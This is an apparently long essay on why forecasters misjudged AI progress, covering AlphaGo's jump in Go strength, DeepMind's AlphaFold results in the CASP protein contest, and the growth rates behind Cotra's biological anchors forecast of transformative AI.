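This version ran on 1,202 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 176 graphics processors (GPUs), while programs at one computer Go event in November 2014 had run on two-core laptops. But even on a single machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, AlphaGo won 499 of 500 games against other programs, according to Wikipedia.

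DeepMind kept the result secret until 27 January 2016. Adrian's (2015) question, *In 2016, will an AI player beat a professionally ranked human*, opened on the forecasting site Metaculus on 22 December, about two months after Fan had lost. Users put the probability at about 30 percent before the news and 90 percent afterwards, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021). Even 30 percent for a single year was much less pessimistic than "another ten years".

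Opinion was divided on whether AlphaGo would beat Lee Sedol. Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* collected predictions in January. Hajin Lee of the International Go Federation gave each side a 50 percent chance. Schaeffer said he would bet on Lee Sedol because AlphaGo had little experience, which had mattered a lot in chess and checkers. He also noted that the chess computer Deep Blue was regularly beating grandmasters in 1989 but took eight more years to beat the world champion, though he thought AlphaGo might get there within a year or two. In a poll on a Go players' forum, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win* (Uberdude, 2016), 80 of 113 voters picked Lee Sedol and 23 picked AlphaGo.

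On Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, one "superforecaster" (a title for people with an excellent forecasting record) gave AlphaGo a 5 to 10 percent chance of winning. He too used chess as his reference class, where nine years passed between a computer's first win over an International Master and the defeat of Garry Kasparov. He also relied on a professional's comment that AlphaGo was bad at timing its moves. Another user asked why DeepMind would schedule the match for March, and offer a million-dollar prize, if it expected to lose. The superforecaster replied that he did not want to read too much into DeepMind's actions. But the other user had a good point, because only DeepMind could test AlphaGo's new versions. The day before the match, the overall forecast for an AlphaGo win was 65 percent on Good Judgment Open and 64 percent on Metaculus.

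Forecasts based on chess failed because they used a rate of progress that no longer applied. In *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science* (2018), a forum discussion, a reader roughly estimated Fan's rating at 3,000 Elo points and Lee's at 3,600. AlphaGo, at about 3,250, had 350 points to make up. At the rate chess programs had improved, about 50 points a year, this would have taken seven years, but AlphaGo did it in five months. Chris Maddison, a member of the team, told Nina Haikara that internal tests had given them confidence, but that no one had expected AlphaGo to improve as much as it did after October.

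### How large was the jump?

DeepMind measured the handicaps between programs. Okun (2017), in *New version of AlphaGo self-trained and much more efficient*, reports that the version that beat Fan could give four stones to Zen or Crazy Stone, the previous best programs, at 6 dan. The version that beat Lee could give three stones to the version that beat Fan, which put it seven stones ahead of the old programs.

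Games against people suggest a smaller gap. Fan's rank of professional 2 dan is equivalent to about 6⅔ amateur dan. The forum reader's figures imply about 200 Elo points per stone, so AlphaGo's 250-point lead over Fan is worth one and a quarter stones. That puts the October version near 8 dan, two stones above the old programs. If Lee counts as 9 dan, a 4–1 win puts the March version just above 10 dan, about four stones above the old programs. These smaller estimates seem more relevant because the forecasts were about beating people, and handicaps between two versions of the same program may exaggerate how much they differ against other opponents.

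The size of the jump in years also depends on where the earlier trend starts. Grace's rate of one stone a year covers three decades. Computer-go.info's data put the leading program at about 6 kyu at the end of 1997. A trend starting there rises eleven stones to 6 dan in 2015, or 0.62 stones a year. Starting in 2012 makes the trend look slower still, because programs needed a four-stone handicap against a 9 dan in both 2012 and 2013. The last row of the table uses half a stone a year to illustrate this slowdown.

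| Earlier trend | 2 stones ahead | 4 stones ahead | 7 stones ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three decades to 2013, 1 stone a year | 2 years | 4 years | 7 years |
| 1997 to 2015, 0.62 a year | 3 years | 6 years | 11 years |
| Slowdown after 2012, 0.5 a year | 4 years | 8 years | 14 years |

These figures assume that the old programs were still improving up to October 2015. If they had already reached 6 dan in 2013 and stayed there, they were two years behind the ordinary rate of progress, and every figure falls by two years. Most of the estimates are below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a moderate discontinuity, and none is close to 100 years.

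Adjusting for hardware could shrink the jump or enlarge it. Suppose AlphaGo's cluster had a hundred times its rivals' computing power, which is 6.6 doublings. Grace found that each doubling added about 100 Elo points in Go, so the extra hardware would add about 660 points, or 3.3 stones. That would explain most of a four-stone lead.

But the gain per doubling shrinks as programs get stronger. The full version of AlphaGo had 25 times as many CPUs as the single-machine version but won only 77 percent of the games between them, which is a lead of 210 Elo points, or about one stone. Constantin (2017), in *Performance Trends in AI*, concludes from DeepMind's tests that exponential growth in hardware brought at most linear growth in Elo. Even if the full version was the one with the four-stone lead, subtracting one stone for its extra hardware leaves a lead of three.

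A forecaster who corrects AlphaGo's result for hardware but not the earlier trend will underestimate the jump. Grace estimated that about half of past progress in Go came from hardware, so better software had added only half a stone a year. At that rate, three stones would be six years of software progress. With the larger allowance for hardware, only 0.7 stones remain, or a little over one year.

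### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, called the win over Fan a "large, sudden jump in strength". Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016) described the victory over Lee as coming a decade early. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, disputed this kind of description in an essay written between the two matches. He thought AlphaGo might be a few years ahead of reported performance, but doubted it was ahead of a trend that properly accounted for hardware, data and effort.

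Brundage's strongest evidence was that AlphaGo had far more resources than most Go programs. Individuals, pairs or university groups had written most of those programs, while DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo. More hardware alone raised AlphaGo from about 2,200 Elo points to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional strength. Brundage argued that comparing AlphaGo with Crazy Stone mixes up two track records, one for small teams with modest computers and another for large teams with enormous ones.

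He also pointed out that other programs were improving quickly. Facebook's program, the work of one or two people, rose by two or three dan within months of adopting neural networks, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016. Later that year, Zen, running on a single server, won one of three even games against Cho Chikun, a professional 9 dan, according to computer-go.info's list of matches. In 2012 it had needed a four-stone handicap against a 9 dan. That is a gain of four stones in four years, which matches the old pace, though one win in three games is weak evidence.

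Brundage was right that "ten years early" is an exaggeration, but an adjusted trend is much more useful for explaining AlphaGo than for predicting it. To make the adjustment in 2013, a forecaster would have had to know that a rich company would soon put a large team and more than a thousand processors to work on Go, which no one could have learned from a curve through the old ratings. In this sense, forecasters missed AlphaGo because of a new entrant, even if its strength was about what one should expect from an entrant with those resources.

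Progress also sped up afterwards. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, notes that programs took more than thirty years to go from beginner to superhuman level. But the version DeepMind revealed in October 2017 beat the version from May of that year in 89 games out of 100. That is a gain of about 360 Elo points in five months, whereas the old trend of one stone a year would have added roughly 200 points in a full year. Matches between related programs may inflate the figure, but the gain looks more like a lasting change in the rate of progress than a single jump.

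### What was visible in 2014 and 2015

Some of the new methods were public. In December 2014, Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey of the University of Edinburgh reported a neural network that predicted experts' moves up to 44 percent of the time. Later that month, Chris Maddison, Aja Huang, Ilya Sutskever and David Silver reported one that did so 55 percent of the time. Without any search, their network beat GNU Go, an older program, in 97 percent of games. An outsider could see that a network could pick good moves on its own, and that search was an obvious thing to add.

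The names on the second paper were also informative, because Huang and Silver were at DeepMind and both had long experience with computer Go. Google had bought the company that year, so the project was unlikely to lack money or hardware. But outsiders could not know how many people DeepMind would assign to it or how large a cluster it would use.

Several people did draw the right conclusion. At a conference in early 2015, Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a form of two-player poker, about Go, and Bowling said it would take five years at most. Alex Champandard, who works on AI for games, recalled that specialists at a gathering around that time generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. Brundage reported both opinions after the win over Fan, when people had reason to remember the better guesses, and nobody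 had surveyed the field systematically. Brundage says he had also publicly disputed Coulom's pessimism well before the result came out.

Some people had a chance to see AlphaGo while it was still weaker than its rivals, as Christiano would predict. Uberdude reported that someone who had attended a talk in February 2015 put the program at around 3 dan, three stones below Zen and Crazy Stone. Eight months later it was near 8 dan. This was a short warning, available mainly to people who had been at the talk, and one rating would not have shown them how fast the program was improving. From December 2014 an outsider had good reason to prefer Bowling's estimate of five years to Coulom's of ten, but very little reason to expect a win over a professional by October 2015.

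## Protein folding: a new entrant overtakes the field

After AlphaGo, DeepMind turned to predicting the shapes of proteins. In 2018 it entered the field's main contest for the first time and won. In 2020 it won again, with predictions so accurate that the organisers declared a large part of the problem solved. The contest had measured progress since 1994, so the earlier trend is easier to establish than it was for Go. Between DeepMind's two entries, a specialist also published an extrapolation.

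### The contest and its score

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape in a laboratory can take years, but the sequence of residues is easy to obtain. As DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) explains, the biochemist Christian Anfinsen argued in 1972 that the sequence should fully determine the shape, so a computer might predict the shape from the sequence. It cannot try every shape, because a typical chain could take roughly $10^{300}$ of them.

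By the early 1990s, several groups had announced successes in predicting protein structures, but some may have known the answers beforehand (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021, *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*). John Moult of the University of Maryland and others therefore started CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Every two years, the organisers send teams the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have just found, or are about to find, but have not published. Teams usually have three weeks to submit their models, which independent assessors score without knowing who made them.

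The main score, the global distance test (GDT), runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay a model over the true shape and calculate the percentage of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions. An ångström is a tenth of a nanometre, a little less than the width of an atom. GDT is the average of the four percentages:

$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

If 30 percent of the residues are within 1 ångström, 50 percent within 2, 80 percent within 4 and all of them within 8, the model scores 65. A random model scores about 20, and one with the right overall shape scores about 50. Above 80, the details are increasingly correct as well. Moult informally considers a score of about 90 competitive with laboratory methods.

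Prediction is much easier if someone has already found the shape of a related protein, because the predictor can use it as a template. CASP's hardest category, free modelling, contains proteins with no detectable relative of known shape.

### Ten flat years

In 1994, predictions for the hardest proteins were essentially random. Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition* gives the best team's median score across all categories as 47 in 1994 and about 60 in 2002, after which the score stagnated. Scores in the hardest category were also roughly flat for the ten years before 2012. Anyone who continued that trend would have expected almost no progress.

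Progress resumed when researchers learned to use evidence from evolution. Different species carry slightly different versions of the same protein. If two residues touch, a mutation in one often favours a matching mutation in the other, so the two tend to change together. Researchers can line up many versions of a protein, look for such pairs, and infer which residues touch. However, if residue A touches B and B touches C, A and C may also seem to change together even if they don't touch. From around 2010, new statistical methods avoided this problem by considering all the pairs at once.

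These methods took several years to improve results in the contest. For a long time, only about 20 percent of even the most confident contact predictions were correct. The best team reached 47 percent in 2016 and 70 percent in 2018, according to the official overview of the 2018 contest, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019). The first gain came mainly from the new statistical methods, and the second mainly from deep neural networks.

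### What a specialist expected after 2018

DeepMind's 2018 program, AlphaFold, predicted distances between residues as well as contacts. In *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*, Senior, Evans and colleagues describe a network that gave a probability for every range of distances between each pair of residues. DeepMind used these probabilities to calculate a penalty for any candidate shape, which was higher when the shape's distances were less likely. It then adjusted the shape in small steps until the penalty stopped falling.

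AlphaFold won, but it produced the best model for only about a third of the targets. On the hardest targets, the best models from any team scored over 60 GDT points, up from around 40 in 2016.

In *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018), Mohammed AlQuraishi, who had entered his own method, called the result roughly "two CASPs in one". The top score in the hardest category had risen about 1.8 times as much as in an average contest between 2012 and 2016. The second team, led by Yang Zhang, had improved by almost exactly the average amount. But that average combined a very small gain in 2014 with a large one in 2016. AlQuraishi noted that the 2016 gain was about as big as DeepMind's and had attracted few headlines.

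He then estimated that if the new trend continued, the mean score in the hardest category would reach about 85 in two more contests, or four years, and the problem of predicting overall shape would be solved. He saw no firm reason to expect this without new ideas. He also suspected that people were a little too optimistic, because DeepMind's entry was a one-time event and its engineering might not bring the same benefit again.

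### The result in 2020

DeepMind's new program, AlphaFold 2, had a median score of 92.4 across all targets and 87.0 in the hardest category. For the hardest proteins, its models usually scored above 80, while the next best models scored below 60.

CASP also compares teams by z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a team's model beats the average model for the same target. The averages below cover all categories and come from CASP's *TS Analysis* for 2018 and 2020.

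| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's average z-score | 1.16 | 2.65 |
| Second team's average z-score | 1.03 (Zhang) | 0.99 (Baker) |
| Targets on which DeepMind was best | About a third | 88 of 97 |

AlphaFold 2 was a new design rather than a refinement of the first program. The first program summarized related sequences as statistics about pairs of residues, predicted the distances between residues from those statistics, and used a separate procedure to find a shape that fit the distances. According to *AlphaFold 2 is here*, the new program searched for similar sequences, extracted information from them with one neural network, and used a second to turn that information into a position for every atom. It then fed the predicted shape back into the first network and repeated the process, which let it correct its own mistakes.

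DeepMind trained the whole system together, so that every part adjusted to improve the final shape. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi explains that a network that only predicts distances can produce an impossible combination, such as residues A and B 5 ångströms apart, B and C also 5, and A and C 20. A network that has to produce an actual shape cannot leave such conflicts for a later step. AlphaFold 2 also worked from the sequences themselves instead of from statistics about pairs of residues, which may have let it find patterns involving three or more residues and ignore misleading related sequences.

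How early the result was depends on the forecast used for comparison. AlQuraishi's trend line put the hardest category at about 85 in 2022, so a score of 87 in 2020 was about two years early. A flat line through the previous decade never reaches 87. A line through only the 2016 and 2018 scores rises by ten points a year and reaches 87 less than a year after the actual result, but few people would have trusted such a short trend.

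AlQuraishi's own judgement about the fine details was further off than his trend line. He recalls that in 2018 he did not expect most targets to score above 90 until the late 2020s, so AlphaFold 2 arrived about eight years earlier than he expected. He remembers his four-year forecast as a median somewhere between 70 and 90, or a typical error of 4 ångströms, which is looser than what he had written. AlphaFold 2's typical error was 1.6 ångströms. When he heard that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, he guessed that it had scored around 80.

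The biologist Venki Ramakrishnan said the advance had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". That may be true, but he said it after the event, and AlQuraishi's recollection suggests that at least one specialist was less pessimistic.

### Why a newcomer can move a record

A contest record is the highest score any team achieves, so a single team can raise it. Suppose five university teams score 36, 38, 40, 42 and 44, and each gains four points per contest. At the next contest, two years later, they score between 40 and 48, but a company enters for the first time and scores 68. The record rises from 44 to 68, rather than to the 48 expected from the university teams' trend.

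| | First contest | Second contest | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five university teams | 40 | 44 | 4 |
| Average of all teams | 40 | 48 | 8 |
| Record | 44 | 68 | 24 |

The new record came ten years earlier than it would have at the old rate of two points a year. The five university teams were exactly on trend, so even a forecaster who had studied them all perfectly would have missed it.

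Most new teams do not overtake the field. In 2020, 97 research groups took part in CASP, so one more group of ordinary quality would have had only about a 1 in 98 chance of taking the record. The risk to a forecast comes from a team with unusual methods or resources.

AlQuraishi judged that a forecast of a 4-ångström error by 2022 would have been about right for the next-best group. His mistake was applying a reasonable forecast for the field to its best team.

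DeepMind had about ten researchers on AlphaFold in 2018, while AlQuraishi put the number of academics working on the problem in the low hundreds. But the academics belonged to dozens of separate groups that often kept their discoveries secret until each contest was over, so a group might spend two years rediscovering what another already knew. DeepMind's advantage was partly that its researchers could share results with each other all the time. The academic groups also had few professional software engineers and a constant turnover of students.

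Computing power seems to have mattered less than it did for AlphaGo. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors for a few weeks, which was modest for a leading AI system but a lot for a university laboratory. AlQuraishi's group had spent two years on networks that worked directly with atoms in three dimensions, and the amount of computing this required had slowed it down. He gives most of the credit to the particular people on DeepMind's team, which is plausible but of little use to a forecaster working from past scores.

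### Was the field ready anyway?

By 2018 the field was probably close enough that another team would soon have made the same advance. Abriata and Dal Peraro, who assessed the hardest targets that year, report in *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13* that many groups came close to atomic detail on twelve hard targets. They described the last two contests as "2 consecutive huge transformations" of the field.

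Other teams also had the main parts of a competitive method. Jinbo Xu's group had shown in 2016 that deep networks greatly improve contact prediction, and a few weeks before the 2018 results it published a method for predicting distances. Some specialists expected Xu's group to win. Zhang's team still predicted simple contacts, but had a much better procedure for folding the chain. AlQuraishi thought combining the two approaches might have rivalled AlphaFold, though the field's secrecy could have delayed such a combination until the next contest, which would put DeepMind's 2018 lead at about two years.

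The explanation works less well for 2020. According to *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, the best team's contact precision rose from 26.7 percent in 2014 to 74.4 percent in 2018 (slightly above the official overview's figure). It reached only 75.1 percent in 2020, even though DeepMind's success that year was much larger than its first in 2018. The measure may have become less useful by then, because it covers only the most confident predictions, and in 2018 the best of these were already perfect for ten of the 31 hardest targets. The 2020 methods also depended less on having many related sequences. Even so, a forecaster who relied on this measure would have missed most of the progress.

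Growing databases do not explain the timing either. AlphaFold 2 could not have worked without the data it learned from, about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over decades. But those structures were public, so they cannot explain DeepMind's lead over other teams. AlQuraishi noted in 2018 that new structures were not appearing at an increasing rate, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that adding sequences from environmental samples had generally helped only a little.

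The other teams kept improving too. In their overview of the 2020 contest, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) report that other groups had overtaken DeepMind's 2018 results. Even these groups' automatic programs, which had only 72 hours per target, roughly matched the best models of 2018. This improvement was partly due to DeepMind, which had explained its first method in enough detail for other groups to reproduce it. David Baker's laboratory, which came second in 2020, had helped to develop a very similar system. A new entrant can therefore speed up the incumbents' progress as well as set a new record.

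Earlier groundwork had made a large advance possible by 2020, but it came then largely because DeepMind had entered the field. Without DeepMind, the field might have reached the same accuracy by combining its own ideas, but judging by the second-placed team's scores in 2020, this would have taken at least one more contest and probably several.

### The warnings before the jump

By the end of 2016, anyone following contact prediction had good reason to stop expecting the flat trend to continue. By the end of 2018, they also knew that DeepMind had won the contest at its first attempt, with a small team and a method it had simplified halfway through. Unlike AlphaGo's success, DeepMind's second success in protein folding therefore came from an entrant already on the public record. A forecaster could at least have asked what the same team might do with two more years.

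Some of the ideas behind AlphaFold 2 were public too. AlQuraishi had published a network that predicted a protein's shape directly from its sequence, and John Ingraham and colleagues had developed another. Neither was competitive with the leading methods, partly because they used much less evolutionary information. A specialist could have guessed that someone would combine this kind of network with more evolutionary information, but not how well the combination would work. AlQuraishi underestimated the result even though he knew the ideas, the people and the scores.

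A few people learned the size of the jump some months before the public heard about the result at the end of November 2020. That August, the organisers and assessors discussed the extraordinary models coming from "group 427", which they later learned was DeepMind. One assessor said the group was either close to solving the problem or cheating. Lupas and colleagues offered a test using a protein from a cell membrane, whose shape they had failed for almost a decade to work out from their laboratory measurements. With AlphaFold 2's model they managed it easily, and the group could not have copied the answer because nobody had yet worked out the shape.

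### What AlphaFold 2 solved

For most proteins, AlphaFold 2 solved the problem of predicting the resting shape of a single chain. In 2020 the best models scored above 90 for about two-thirds of the 96 targets, and nearly all of those models were DeepMind's. Only five of DeepMind's 93 models scored below 70. Three of the five were of proteins that belonged to larger assemblies. Such assemblies can change a protein's shape, and the teams had no specific information about them. Laboratories had determined the shapes of the other two proteins by a method often used on flexible proteins. For one of these, Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that the best models fitted the laboratory's data better than the laboratory's own structure did.

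Predictions of how several proteins fit together improved only slightly that year. AlphaFold 2 also could not predict how a protein moves, or how it changes when a drug binds to it. AlQuraishi regarded most of the remaining problems as engineering, meaning specialists now knew roughly what steps to take, even if the work would be hard. The exception was how a chain folds, which he thought might take 5, 10 or 100 years to understand.

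In July 2022, DeepMind released predicted shapes for nearly every catalogued protein. AlphaFold 2 was still ahead at that year's contest. Proteopedia's *Theoretical models* gives it a mean score of 73 when run automatically on its default settings, compared with 61.6 for ESMFold, the next-best program in the comparison. The 73 does not mean that AlphaFold 2 had become worse, because the proteins were different and a few bad models lower a mean more than a median. In 2024, DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. This fits AlQuraishi's view that complexes would be a matter of engineering, but AlphaFold 3 still predicts finished shapes, not the path a chain takes to reach them.

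## The biological anchors forecast: one wrong growth rate

Forecasters missed AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 partly because a company with unusual methods and resources entered the field. A forecast can also fail because of a single wrong number. The clearest case is the biological anchors model, which Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, built in 2019 and 2020. Its median date was about 2050. By 2026 many of her assumptions had held up well, but algorithms had improved much faster than she assumed.

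The AI she forecast has not arrived, so nobody knows yet how many years off her date was. Her inputs are easier to judge, because we can now compare them with several years of data.

### How much computation would it take?

Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) estimates when some project could first afford enough computation to train a single transformative model, meaning one with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. The report measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took roughly $10^{23}$ FLOP.

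Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised the calculation in a comment on Cotra's post. It starts with Cotra's guess that the human brain does the equivalent of about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. She multiplied this by ten to estimate what an AI model would need with 2020 software. Shah explains that some conversion is necessary because the brain's figure never changes, so using it directly would give the same requirement in 1980 as in 2020, as if algorithms had not improved in between.

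A model that performs $10^{16}$ FLOP per second would have about $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters if its ratio of parameters to FLOP per second were similar to that of existing networks. Extrapolating from smaller language models, Shah estimates that it would need about $10^{13}$ training examples. If the model spends one second on each example, training takes $10^{16} \times 10^{13} = 10^{29}$ FLOP. Cotra's own estimate is about ten times higher. Shah suspects this is because she combined whole probability distributions, while he multiplied medians.

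Some tasks take much longer than a second to learn from. A model that predicts the next word finds out at once whether it was right, but a model learning to do scientific research might have to work for months before getting any useful feedback. Cotra called this delay the effective horizon. If it lasts $H$ seconds, the requirement is

$$R \approx H \times 10^{30}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The effective horizon concerns training, unlike the time horizon defined earlier.

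Cotra did not know $H$, so she divided the possibilities into three ranges. She also added three anchors based on other ways of counting the computation, and gave each of the six a weight.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain performs by age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback within 17 minutes | $10^{32}$ | 20% |
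| Medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | $10^{37}$ | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems have ever performed | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | | 10% |

The medians come from a guide by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and the weights come from Shah. Epoch AI lists weights of 15 percent for the short horizon and 20 percent for the long one, which would make the forecast slightly later.

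The extreme anchors are the easiest to follow. A brain running at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second for 32 years, or about $10^9$ seconds, performs $10^{24}$ FLOP. That is only ten times the computation DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, its program for playing StarCraft II. Cotra raised the figure to allow for less efficient engineering, but it still implied that transformative AI might already be within reach, so she gave this anchor little weight. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about $10^{21}$ of our ancestors were alive at any time, each with the nervous system of a nematode worm.

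### How soon could anyone afford it?

AlphaStar's final training run cost about $1 million for $10^{23}$ FLOP. Cotra expected the largest run to cost about $1 billion by 2025, and this budget to double every two years after that, up to a limit of 1 percent of the largest economy's annual output. That limit was a little above what she thought governments had been willing to spend on efforts like the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. She also expected the amount of computation a dollar buys to double every 2.5 years. At those prices, a $1 billion run in 2025 would use about $4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP.

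Better algorithms would meanwhile reduce the computation needed. Cotra assumed that the requirement would halve every two to three years. Taking 2.5 years as the middle of that range, effective compute would grow each year after 2025 by a factor of

$$2^{1/2} \times 2^{1/2.5} \times 2^{1/2.5} \approx 1.41 \times 1.32 \times 1.32 \approx 2.5$$

The three factors are spending, computation per dollar and algorithms. Each levels off eventually in Cotra's model, so growth is slower in later decades.

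For any year, the model gives the probability that a project can afford the required computation. Epoch AI reports about 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. After varying the inputs, she considered medians between 2040 and 2080 plausible. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalls that the forecast was close to her overall view at the time, which included roughly a 15 percent chance by 2036.

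Some readers already suspected that the forecast date was too late. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky wrote that the model seemed more likely to be too conservative, partly because ingenuity might make training far more efficient. But he kept his own estimates close to Cotra's because he preferred to err on the side of caution.

### Where the algorithmic rate came from

Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) quotes her explanation. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019. They stopped training each model once it matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner. The 2019 model, EfficientNet-B0, needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet had. The computation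 needed therefore halved about every 16 months, which is a 1.7-fold efficiency gain each year.

Other evidence pointed to similar rates. The time software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on the same hardware had halved about every 13 months for 21 years. Katja Grace's study of six domains, which supplied the trend for Go, suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then lengthened the halving time to two to three years, which lowers the yearly gain to about 1.3-fold. She reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark, but not for a transformative model that nobody has trained. That model might also need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control. These reasons are sensible, but she acknowledged that others might adjust the rate the other way.

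Alexander thinks the main problem was the choice of task. According to research he cites, the measured rate of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold between easy and hard tasks. By 2019, matching AlexNet was an easy task, and researchers had already found the simplest ways to reduce the compute it required. There was more room for improvement at the frontier.

Small differences in a yearly rate grow large when they compound. Over ten years, a yearly 1.3-fold gain saves a factor of about 14, a 1.7-fold gain about 200, and a threefold gain about 59,000. If the true rate was threefold, as several later estimates suggest, Cotra's downward adjustment from 1.7 caused about a third of her error, measured in orders of magnitude, and the 1.7-fold figure itself caused the rest.

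### What later measurements found

Researchers usually define algorithmic progress as a fall in the training computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI notes in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the name is slightly misleading because better training data also counts.

Several estimates put the gain at about three- or fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 review of work on large language models (LLMs), lists three of them. Epoch AI found that the required computation halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold yearly gain. Gundlach and colleagues got about threefold from the falling prices of openly available models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. In 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, guessed about fourfold.

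Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a higher figure by a different method. They combined results from 38 benchmarks to give each of 179 models a single ability score, $C$. They then related the score to the model's training computation, $F$:

$$C = k \log F + b$$

Here $k$ measures how much extra computation improves ability, and $b$ measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of $k$ comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe, from three generations of its Llama family. The average value of $k$ was 0.168. Among leading models, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given score fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about six, each year.

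The sixfold figure is a central estimate in a range from 1 to 50. The result depends heavily on $k$, and the three Llama generations give yearly gains of about 5, 4 and 20. The method also assumes that algorithms improve equally fast at every scale of computation, an assumption Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test.

The highest estimate is for catch-up, the fall in the computation needed to train a model that matches an earlier one's abilities. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, estimates that this requirement fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. It compares this with the threefold yearly rate that an earlier paper, also led by Ho, found for 2012 to 2023. Dropping just two models noticeably lowers the 60-fold figure, and the data leave out many proprietary models whose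 training computation is unknown.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic used less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. That is less than a quarter of the $4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP that Cotra's inputs imply for the largest run of 2025.

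Anthropic reached the frontier with less computation than Cotra expected such projects to use, which makes faster algorithmic progress the more likely source of her error. Other companies may have trained larger models, so this does not show that she overestimated the largest run anywhere. Anthropic's lower use of computation also makes Alexander's remark that improvement since 2020 "really has come from compute" look too simple, though Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

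### From the growth rate to the date

In 2025, John Crox compared data from Epoch AI with the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, who had extended her model. According to Alexander's summary, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Physical computation alone grew 3.6-fold a year, the rate they had expected from physical computation and algorithms combined, and better algorithms provided a further threefold gain.

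Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and on the price of computation. They made a smaller mistake by leaving out the increasing length of training runs. Their largest error was expecting algorithms to improve by 30 percent a year, when the gain was about 200 percent. Correcting that number alone raises the expected growth from 3.6-fold to 8.3-fold, which closes about three quarters of the gap between forecast and actual growth on a logarithmic scale.

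Alexander describes AGI as needing about twelve orders of magnitude more training computation than GPT-3. That would be $10^{35}$ FLOP in 2020 terms, a little above the medium-horizon anchor. The formula given earlier for closing a gap in computation gives a date for each growth rate.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date, counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold, from Cotra's inputs after 2025 | 30 | 2050 |
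| 3.6-fold, as Alexander reports her expectation | 22 | 2042 |
| 8.3-fold, with only the algorithmic rate corrected | 13 | 2033 |
| 10.7-fold, as observed | 12 | 2032 |

The 3.6-fold rate gives 2042, about ten years before Cotra's median. Much of the gap comes from a slowdown in her model that a single average does not show. Effective compute grows quickly until 2025, while budgets rise toward $1 billion, and then by only about 2.5-fold a year. The observed rate might slow too. The twelve-year figure assumes that it continues until 2032, but budgets cannot keep multiplying forever.

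### Davidson's model with feedback

In 2023, Davidson, who also devised the semi-informative priors described earlier, published a successor to Cotra's model, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. It adds the effect of AI that automates some work before it can do everything. This effect matters most in hardware and software research. If AI does part of that research, chips and algorithms improve faster, which makes the next AI more capable and lets it do more of the research.

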